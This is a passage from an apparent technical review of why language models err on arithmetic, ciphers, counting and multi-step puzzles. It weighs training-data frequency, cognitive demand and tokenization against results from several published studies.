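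| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, answering directly | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Two digits, step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Two digits, step by step, with 16 examples | 100% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Four digits, step by step | 24% | 15% | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Finding the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

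Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Base 16 has the largest addition table of the four and needs letters for six of its digits, yet GPT-4 did better in it than in base 9, a result explained by frequency rather than demand.

However, this advantage had disappeared by four-digit sums, on which GPT-4 scored 15% in base 9 and 9% in base 16. It was also nearly gone when the prompt included 16 worked examples, and with two examples GPT-4 was more accurate in base 9. The familiarity of base 16 seems to have helped mainly on short sums when the prompt had no examples.

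Wu and colleagues also argue for memorization from the longer sums, reasoning that memorized sums shouldn't get much harder as they get longer. Between two and four digits, accuracy fell by only 15 points in base 10, compared with 24 to 65 points in the other bases. But base 10 started close to 100%, where the same change in log-odds changes accuracy by fewer points. In log-odds, accuracy fell by 2.4 in base 10, 1.3 in base 9 and 1.6 in base 8, which gives little sign that base 10 was unusually resistant to longer sums.

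Wu and colleagues tried to make the tasks in each pair equally difficult but admit that this isn't always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and answers in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which models had to name a given note of a well-known tune in a different key. A model could recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, as many musicians would, which adds a step. Similarly, to add in base 9, a model might convert the numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the result back. The unfamiliar task would then be more demanding for the model because of what it had learned before.

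The chess result is harder to attribute to extra steps. Working step by step, GPT-4 correctly judged the legality of 88% of ordinary four-move openings, but only 54% after some pieces swapped starting squares, where guessing would give 50%. It named the pieces' new starting squares without error, and the rules for moving them hadn't changed. Its accuracy on ordinary openings may have come mostly from the many games in its training data.

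In a test of compass directions, PaLM-2 scored higher with north and south swapped (95%) than in the usual arrangement (84%) when it worked step by step, but slightly lower (88% against 90%) when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting software measures distance downward from the top of the screen. This may explain the higher score, but unlike McCoy and colleagues, they did not count how common any of their conditions are in text, and explanations of this kind are easy to find after the fact.

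### Reasoning models and ceiling effects

In October 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1, the OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

Output probability still affected o1's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to use more tokens in its hidden chain of thought when the answer was improbable, in all four tasks tested: ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal.

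The effect of task frequency seemed to have disappeared in o1, which scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five pairs of tasks. Its accuracy was 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters. GPT-4 had scored 3% on the second-letter task.

Scores this high can hide a difference (a ceiling effect). Suppose a model's ability exceeds an item's demand by 6 units on the logistic curve, and a rare version of the task adds 1 unit of difficulty. Accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.3%. With 100 items of each kind, you would expect fewer than one error in either group, so the test could not detect the difference.

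McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i", so that it had to compare at least the second letters. It now did better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher task, the gap between shifts of 13 and 12 reappeared when the hidden sentences were improbable.

This doesn't necessarily mean that frequency matters only when a task is demanding, since a constant penalty for rare versions would produce the same pattern. Accuracy near 100% also doesn't prove that frequency has no effect.

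Token counts have no such ceiling, and o1 used far more tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was almost identical. It used about the same number for both versions of Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting. But a longer chain of thought shows only that the model did more work. A model that has not memorized a method for shift 12 may have to write out every step, so the rare cipher can take that model more steps.

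Tests of later reasoning models suggest that chains can also run long because the correct answer isn't real English. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used shift ciphers whose answers were random strings of letters. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 0% at shifts of 3, 6 and 9. It kept rechecking its answers because they weren't real words, and ran out of tokens before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the researchers' example after a long chain in which it repeatedly wrote that the result "does not make sense in English", but then failed to encode a text with a shift of 3.

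QwQ failed because the answer was improbable, even though it may have decoded the letters correctly. Checking whether an answer looks like English is sensible when most hidden messages are English. A person might do the same, but would presumably stop once told to expect nonsense.

*CipherBank* (2025) also tests DeepSeek-R1, using a set of decryption problems. All the models it tests made many errors on names when decoding the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword sets a different shift for each letter. Names are harder to guess from context than most words, so the errors are consistent with an effect of output probability. But the Vigenère cipher is also more demanding than an ordinary shift cipher, and the finding doesn't show whether common words of the same length would have been easier. The o1 study is better evidence because it compared probable and improbable answers to the same task.

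### The researchers' replies, and what people would do

McCoy and colleagues anticipated the objection that better prompts would remove the failures. They claim only that accuracy differs between items, so higher overall accuracy wouldn't contradict them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers, and giving models more examples raised accuracy on some tasks, but the effects of probability and task frequency remained. They add that finding the predicted difference in one setting is enough to support their claim, even if models get nearly every item right in others.

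This is a fair defense of their original experiments, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because if a new model scores 100% on every version, someone can always try a harder version. The size of the effect at a stated level of difficulty would be more informative, and users could judge from it whether to worry about the effect.

*Embers of Autoregression* answers the objection that rare tasks are more complex mainly by noting that all 25 shift ciphers need the same basic skills of counting and moving through the alphabet. Smaller shifts should, if anything, be easier, yet GPT-4 did far better at a shift of 13 than at most smaller ones. This argument is convincing for shifts of 1, 2 and 3, but less so for second-letter acronyms or Pig Latin, where a habit interferes with the task.

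Human data would help settle how much of the difficulty comes from missing cues and old habits, but neither McCoy and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested people on their tasks. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less affected than models, because people can deliberately follow a procedure and track it in working memory. They still expect some effect. People do better on practiced tasks than on similar new ones, and earlier experiments found that people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think people would probably also turn "owl" into "own".

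Wu and colleagues suspect that people might do worse at base-9 arithmetic under time pressure but could answer correctly with enough time to check. They acknowledge that their models may not have had an equivalent chance to check. A fair comparison would give people the same problems with pencil and paper and measure both their time and their errors, since an adult who reverses a scrambled sentence perfectly might still take longer than with an ordinary one.

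## Tokenization as a third explanation for arithmetic and spelling errors

A language model receives text as tokens, each of which may hold several letters or digits, whereas a person decoding a cipher or adding two numbers can see every letter and digit. Some of the model's errors on these tasks could therefore come from where the tokenizer divides the text, rather than from how common the text is or how much reasoning the task requires.

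### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters (strictly, bytes, the units in which computers store text) and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. Suppose a corpus contains only "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" once.

| Step | Pair joined | Times it occurs | "the" | "then" | "hen" |
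|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | t h e | t h e n | h e n |
| 1 | h + e | 8 | t he | t he n | he n |
| 2 | t + he | 7 | the | the n | he n |
| 3 | the + n | 2 | the | then | he n |

If the process stops here, "then" is one token but "hen" is two, although "hen" is shorter. The tokenizer splits new text into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

Frequency therefore affects which strings get their own token and, later, how much training the model gets on each one. A rare word usually has more tokens than a common word of the same length, and the model has also had less training on it.

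Plain BPE divides numbers just as unevenly. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that in GPT-3's tokenizer, some three-digit numbers had their own token and others didn't, and four-digit numbers split in several different ways. OpenAI changed this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer has a token for every one-, two- and three-digit number.

### Splitting long numbers from the left or the right

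GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left, whereas people who write commas in numbers start from the right. Take 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, an example from Singh and Strouse:

| | Split from the left | Split from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

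On the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it. On the left, 830 + 352 is 1182, and a carry from the next group makes it 1183. That is one digit too long for a token, so the model has to write 118 and put the 3 at the start of the next token, and the groups no longer line up from there on.

Singh and Strouse tested this on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. They could send the models only text, not tokens, so they added commas to the numbers to force the digits to be grouped into tokens from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

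The frequency of commas in large numbers probably doesn't explain the gain, because spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well, and people rarely write numbers like 8#302#080. The extra tokens alone don't explain it either, because commas placed from the left, as in 830,208,0, often lowered accuracy.

In a larger set of 1,300 additions split from the left, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right when the answer had more digits than either number. In nearly all its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which has to move into the next token like the 3 in the example, was wrong. With a split from the right, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of the 1,300, so the longer answers weren't too demanding in themselves. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect.

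Singh and Strouse also looked for a frequency effect, using the order in which BPE created the tokens as a rough measure of how common they were. When numbers were split from the left and GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong token, that token was more common than the correct one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The gap had narrowed in GPT-4 by June 2023, but it widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which was presumably a smaller model.

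### Digits in newer models

Developers still disagree about how to split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split them into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. The paper also cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens improved arithmetic.

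In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Splitting the numbers into tokens from the right instead of the left, without adding commas or anything else to the text, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. The model and the problems stayed the same, so tokenization caused about half of the original errors. It may have caused more, since the model had never been trained on the new splits.

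*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small models from scratch to do three-digit addition. The models had the same design and training examples, but some represented each number as three tokens and others as one. This difference affected how well they learned, mainly by changing how they had to write the answers.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests why the tokenization of answers matters. If the answer to a sum is 578, a model with a single token for that number must compute the whole sum before it writes anything, while a model with single-digit tokens only has to compute the next digit. Tokenization thus changes the cognitive demand of each step, which a person rating the question by reading it wouldn't notice.

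Tokenization can also change how often a model sees each token. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned six-digit addition with tokens of either three or six digits. A number's last digit could be recovered from the model's internal representation with three-digit tokens, but not with six-digit tokens. However, there are up to a million six-digit tokens and only about a thousand three-digit ones, so the model also saw each six-digit token far less often. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference in frequency from the effect of how the numbers were split.

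### Counting letters

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) recounts that, until recently, language models confidently gave the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". If the tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two tokens that don't show their letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could still find the answer by learning that "straw" has one r and "berry" has two, then adding them.

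Models learn a lot about spelling. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens, and it misspelled one, writing "beckend" for "backend". Knowing how a token is spelled may still be easier than using that knowledge in another task.

In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. They compared plain strings, in which the tokenizer merges letters, with a format that gave each letter its own token.

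| Length of string | Chain of thought | Plain string | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | No | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 | Yes | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 | No | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 | Yes | 2.0% | 56.1% |

When the model used a chain of thought, separating the letters removed 94% of the errors on short strings and 55% on long ones. Without a chain of thought, separating the letters made almost no difference on long strings, so the amount of counting causes errors independently of tokenization.

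The merging of letters into tokens may not explain the whole gain either. Putting spaces between the letters should give about one letter per token, but on short strings with a chain of thought it raised accuracy only to 58.4%. The better format may have helped partly because it looked more like a list.

When the letters were separated and GPT-4o-mini used chain-of-thought reasoning, it counted z's more accurately than e's in the longest strings (74.8% against 70.7%). Under the frequency account, it should have counted e's more accurately, because e is far more common in English.

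*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary words of 4 to 10 letters. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether the models counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). Accuracy correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the correct count (−0.31). Tokenization mattered more for finding a letter's position, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

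The weak result for counting doesn't rule out an effect of tokenization, because two opposing effects could cancel out. A word split into more tokens is usually rarer, but its tokens are also shorter and so carry more information about its letters.

The correlation with the correct count could come from guessing. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word, which is correct whenever the letter occurs once. This pattern looks more like a bias toward a common answer than a tokenization problem.

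Zheng and colleagues again ran the more direct test. They had Llama-3.1-8B count letters in strings that were normally one token, then gave it the same strings one character at a time. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so splitting the strings removed only about a fifth of the errors.

More tokens don't always make counting harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted list items more accurately when the items were random strings, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens. The random strings were also easier to tell apart.

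### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models avoid the problem by reading and writing text one byte at a time, which in English means one character. Researchers often test them on CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as deleting every "e" from "there".

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and ordinary token models on about the same amount of text. With 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE and the token model 80.8%. The byte model also used more computation on that text and was trained with some extra techniques, so tokenization may not account for the whole difference.

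Direct access to letters evidently isn't enough for a model to edit them reliably. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model spelled words out correctly 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a token model. But it deleted letters correctly only 22.3% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the token model, and it was slightly worse at inserting them.

Practice may matter more than tokenization. *Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model and trained it further on text that included some letter exercises, which made up about 0.04% of the training text and used none of CUTE's test words. The model's CUTE score rose from 56.9 to 78.6. When Olmo 3 got the same extra training but kept its original tokenizer, it scored 72.9, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the training. This fits the frequency account, since people seldom write out exercises of this kind.

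### How tokenization can pass for frequency or demand

If a model reverses the letters of common words more accurately than those of rare words, the cause could be the words' frequency or the rare words' extra tokens. With numbers, an effect of tokenization can be mistaken for an effect of cognitive demand. GPT-4 has a single token for any two-digit number, but it splits a four-digit number into three digits and one, and a five-digit answer into three and two. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on four-digit sums than on two-digit ones, but the longer sums had more columns and also tokens that lined up less well by place value.

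The simplest way to control for tokenization is to match items on the number of tokens or include that number in a regression. Neither method accounts for how common each token is in the training data or whether the token boundaries fall in places that help with the task.

Another control is to give the same items to models with different tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is split into between 4 and 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. If the splits cause the errors, different items should be hard for different models. But these models usually have different training text too, which could also change which items are hard.

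*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) removes that confound with fourteen models that share a design, a corpus and a training budget, and differ only in their tokenizers. But a tokenizer with longer tokens lets a model read more text for the same number of tokens, as Singh and Strouse note. Matching the amount of text instead would give the models different amounts of computation.

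### Which findings survive the controls

Zhang and colleagues' reversal tests partly address whether tokenization explains the advantage of common words. Using a chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini reversed 54.2% of sequences of 5 to 10 items made from common words and 39.1% of those made from other words. When the items were in a list, which kept them in separate tokens, it reversed 66.6% and 56.5%, so the advantage of common words shrank from about 15 points to about 10.

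McCoy and colleagues also found that the probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in ciphers, reversal and Pig Latin, even in regressions that controlled for the number of input and output tokens. Their acronym questions all had the same number of tokens, so token count cannot explain the effect there.

The same regressions support the view that GPT-4 does better on more common ciphers. When it answered directly, it did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 2. With a chain of thought, that difference was no longer significant, but GPT-4 did significantly better at 13 than at 12. Tokenizers also seem to split enciphered text about equally badly whichever cipher produced it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that a Caesar cipher multiplied the number of tokens by 2.48, and Atbash,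 which reverses the alphabet, by 2.44. So tokenization may help explain why ciphers are hard, but it probably doesn't explain why a shift of 12 is harder than a shift of 13.

Prabhakar and colleagues matched their answers more closely by making each one a three-letter token followed by a four-letter token. GPT-4 still did far better when the answer was probable. However, the tokens in "xcbrouw" are presumably rarer than those in "mariner", so the model may have learned their spelling less well.

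Tokenization may explain why GPT-4 sometimes decoded every letter of a nonsense string and then wrote the wrong word. A person could simply copy the letters, but the model had to assemble them into longer tokens that it had seldom used. Weaker models make mistakes at this even with real words. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, the token model joined spelled-out letters correctly 80.6% of the time, and the byte-level model did so 91.7% of the time. Testing byte-level models on ciphers with probable and improbable answers would help check this explanation, but apparently nobody has done so.

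Tokenization can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on two-digit sums in base 9 than in base 10, because a problem such as 35 + 46 has the same tokens in both bases and each answer is a single token. The evidence from bases 11 and 16 is less clear, because they use letters as digits. In the counting tasks, 29 and 30 are also single tokens for GPT-4, so tokenization doesn't explain why it did better when the answer was the more common number.

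The multiplication results for GPT-J are more doubtful. Its tokenizer used plain BPE for numbers, so a common product might be one token and a rarer product with the same number of digits might be two. The correlation between a number's frequency and the model's accuracy could partly reflect this difference in tokenization. GPT-J's tokenizer is public, so researchers could check by comparing only products that split in the same way.

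## Whether the number of steps or their familiarity explains multi-step failure

Long multiplication takes many small steps, and a slip in any of them usually spoils the answer. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, a problem with n steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve a twenty-step problem about 82% of the time. Under these assumptions, models fail longer problems more often even when no single step is hard. This is the simplest version of the view that multi-step tasks are difficult because of their cognitive demand.

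Unfamiliar steps can produce the same decline. Suppose that 17 of the 20 steps each succeed with probability 0.99, while the other three are rare in training text and each succeed with probability 0.7. The chance of getting all 20 right falls to 29%. Twenty familiar steps that each succeed with probability 0.94 would give the same figure, so final answers alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing longer problems wouldn't help, because if three in every 20 steps are unfamiliar, both explanations predict about 8% success for 40 steps and 2% for 60.

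### When errors lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) came close to varying only the number of steps. Models received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and had to keep a running total as they were given words from it. Every step was the same lookup and addition, so longer tasks didn't contain rarer steps. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time. But when it answered without a chain of thought, its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 steps. The number of steps evidently matters even when each one is familiar.

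The formula still doesn't fit, because accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. More errors made the models less accurate at the hundredth turn. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from next-word prediction, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with errors. If so, part of the drop in accuracy over extra steps comes from which text is probable rather than from the reasoning the steps require. Qwen3's reasoning versions did not show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

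Reasoning models also managed far longer sums in one go. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By the formula, this is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude, so a small difference in the error rate per step greatly changes how long a sum a model can complete.

In *seqBench* (2025), models were much more likely to make a mistake at step 5 of an 80-step problem than at step 5 of a 20-step one. A fixed error rate per step would make the mistake equally likely in both.

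A model may also be more familiar with some problem lengths than others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model whose training examples all had two steps. Given a problem that needed only one, it padded its working to two steps and got the answer wrong. Sinha and colleagues did not control for how often each length appears in training text, where long sums are presumably rarer than short ones.

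### Multiplication as a graph of smaller calculations

*Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), is the best-known attempt to measure how familiar individual steps are. They represented each problem as a graph of smaller calculations. For 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write the 3 and carry the 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and join the digits to get 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of calculations.

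GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell toward zero as the numbers grew. Its accuracy fell similarly on logic puzzles about the attributes of several houses as the number of houses and attributes increased. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

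Dziri and colleagues also checked how often the partial calculations in each test problem's graph had appeared in the training data. These calculations had appeared more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They conclude that the model was matching familiar pieces of working instead of applying a general method.

The compared pieces had equal depth, so the number of steps can't easily explain the difference. But they may have differed in other demands, such as whether they involve carrying. If pieces without a carry were also more common in the training data, their ease could account for some of the difference.

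The written steps may not show how the model reached its answer, either. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, its steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it may have seen many of the products in its original training text. However, there are 810,000 multiplications of that size, and most are unlikely to appear there often. The model may have computed part of the answer without relying on the steps it wrote.

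They also proved that errors accumulate under certain assumptions. If a correct calculation goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one returns to the right track with probability at most c, then the chance of success after very many steps is at most

c / (c + ε)

With ε at 0.01 and c at 0.001, the limit is 9%. Dziri and colleagues were considering accidental recovery, but the same formula applies to deliberate correction. If a model noticed and fixed an error with probability 0.09 at each later step, the limit would be 90%. The decline in GPT-3 and GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to what reasoning models can do, because they often check their work.

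### Changing the names, numbers and clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. Average scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, although the reasoning required stayed the same. When both changed, the average score of Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95% to 94.9%.

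The drops could mean that some models had seen the original questions in training. Harder arithmetic is a less likely cause, since the two models that Mirzadeh and colleagues checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. The drops might also be partly due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of them statistically significant, but concede that these drops would not be significant under the two-sample test that critics prefer.

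They then made the questions longer. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after 10 minutes. The first added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10. In a separate set of questions, they added a clause that was irrelevant to the answer.

| Model | Standard length | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
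|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by a roughly constant proportion, with each added clause multiplying it by about 0.89. For Gemma, the first added clause multiplied accuracy by 0.86 and the second by 0.61. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider such accelerating losses a sign of pattern matching. But the second clause may simply be harder, because a conditional discount takes more work than another price change. They acknowledge that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

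The added steps made no clear difference to the reasoning model o1-preview, but the irrelevant clauses still did. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The problem requires the same steps with or without the remark about size, so the number of steps can't explain the error. The frequency account can explain it, because the numbers in school problems usually matter and a model may have learned to use them all. The demand account can too, if it counts ignoring a distraction as a demand on attention.

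### Puzzles that get longer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose length they could set. In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

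"The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to near zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help, so finding a plan was probably not the main obstacle.

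A fixed error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 97%, a fixed error rate predicts 78% accuracy with eight disks, which take 255 moves. But Claude's eight-disk solutions were almost always wrong, with the first error typically around move 40.

Comparing different puzzles gives more direct evidence about familiarity. Claude could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web. That is plausible, but they did not count examples of either puzzle.

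Lawsen (2025) offers a different explanation in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution doesn't make the puzzle difficult. River Crossing requires looking ahead to avoid illegal combinations. Shojaee and colleagues answer that an 11-move River Crossing has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, but a model that knows the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search.

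Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study marked models wrong for not solving these cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version. They note that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

The dispute over output length is less clear-cut. Lawsen estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for 12 or 13 disks, so the models failed well before they reached it. Lawsen argues that they chose to stop early, and cites a model that abbreviated its answer "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves near the start of a solution.

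In a small test, Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. A model that writes the program doesn't have to list thousands of moves. But the program is also a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues say that such programs are probably in the training data. The test therefore both reduced the number of steps and made the answer more familiar.

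Later retests support parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still failed at about eight disks. In River Crossing, however, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three.

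The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over, which takes 197 crossings and never leaves an actor without their agent. The five-pair puzzle takes far fewer moves, but few sequences work. The planning each move requires explains this result better than the number of moves does. The familiarity of the ferry routine could also explain it, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think exposure to similar patterns in training may matter.

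*BeyondBench* (2025) found that most models with downloadable weights did well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. GPT-5 scored 71.68% on the benchmark's hardest set of problems, but that set covers a range of puzzles, so the score doesn't show how many disks it would take for GPT-5 to fail.

### Harder, recombined and new kinds of problem

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three ways in which a maths problem can differ from those a model has practiced:

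- It can be a harder version of the same problem. A model that has practiced counting the rectangles formed by lines in an octagon has to count them in a 12-sided figure.
- It can combine two practiced skills. For example, a model that has practiced finding common factors of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- It can look familiar but need a new approach, because the practiced method fails or takes far too long.

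A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested on each kind of change. On logic puzzles, training on easy versions raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on other easy ones and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it raised accuracy by 31 points on easy problems and by 8 on harder ones. On the hardest common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on every easier level.

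Training on two skills separately usually helped little with problems that combined them. If a model had 69% accuracy on each skill and only had to use one after the other, the formula would predict 48% accuracy on the combination. But Sun and colleagues chose problems that can't be solved by applying the skills in sequence. The low scores could mean that the combination was unfamiliar, or that working out how to combine the skills was an extra demand.

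On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. Training lowered it by 30 points on one kind of matrix problem, where the model had scored 70% before training. This looks like an effect of familiarity, since practice had strengthened a method that didn't suit the new problems. However, the new approaches also required more insight, and Sun and colleagues did not measure how often either method occurs in the original training text.

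The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini fell to near zero as the problems became harder. In DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at matrix problems, calculation took up about 65% of the chain of thought at the easiest level and under 40% at the hardest, while guesses became more common. Its calculations were more accurate on the harder problems, so accumulated arithmetic errors can't explain the whole decline.

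### What the newly solved open problems rule out

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof ("OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). Nobody had written this disproof before, so the model did not succeed because the answer was a common string in its training text. The more probable answer may even have been the wrong one, since most earlier writing about the conjecture presumably didn't call it false.

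Long proofs also show that errors don't have to accumulate until failure is certain. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the proof of the hypothesis Levent Alpöge found with Claude that month came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) confirms a version with 76,000 lines. If each line had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong and nobody corrected anything, even the shorter version would have about a 0.05% chance of being entirely right. With a checker, a model can find and replace wrong lines.

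These results leave open whether the models succeeded mainly because the sub-steps were familiar. A new proof may consist largely of standard inferences that each appear in thousands of papers, so that only their combination is new. To find out, researchers would have to divide the proof into steps and count how often each occurs in the model's training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. They would also have to count the steps the model practiced during reinforcement learning.

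A list of solved problems also can't show whether models fail mainly on problems that need rare techniques, because it leaves out the failures. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems most often mentioned in papers had been resolved in the previous six months, in a wave of AI results. Mathematicians could compare the techniques behind those 32 with the ones they expect the other 68 to need, but they can't be certain what an unsolved problem will need.

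### Crossing the number of steps with their frequency

A crossed design would also work for the steps within a problem. Researchers could invent a set of operations that are equally simple, such as different rules for replacing one letter with another, and train a model on some of them far more often than on others. They would then test it on chains that contain different numbers of common and rare operations. Using the error rates from the opening example, the results would be:

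| Length of chain | No rare steps | Three rare steps |
|---|---|---|
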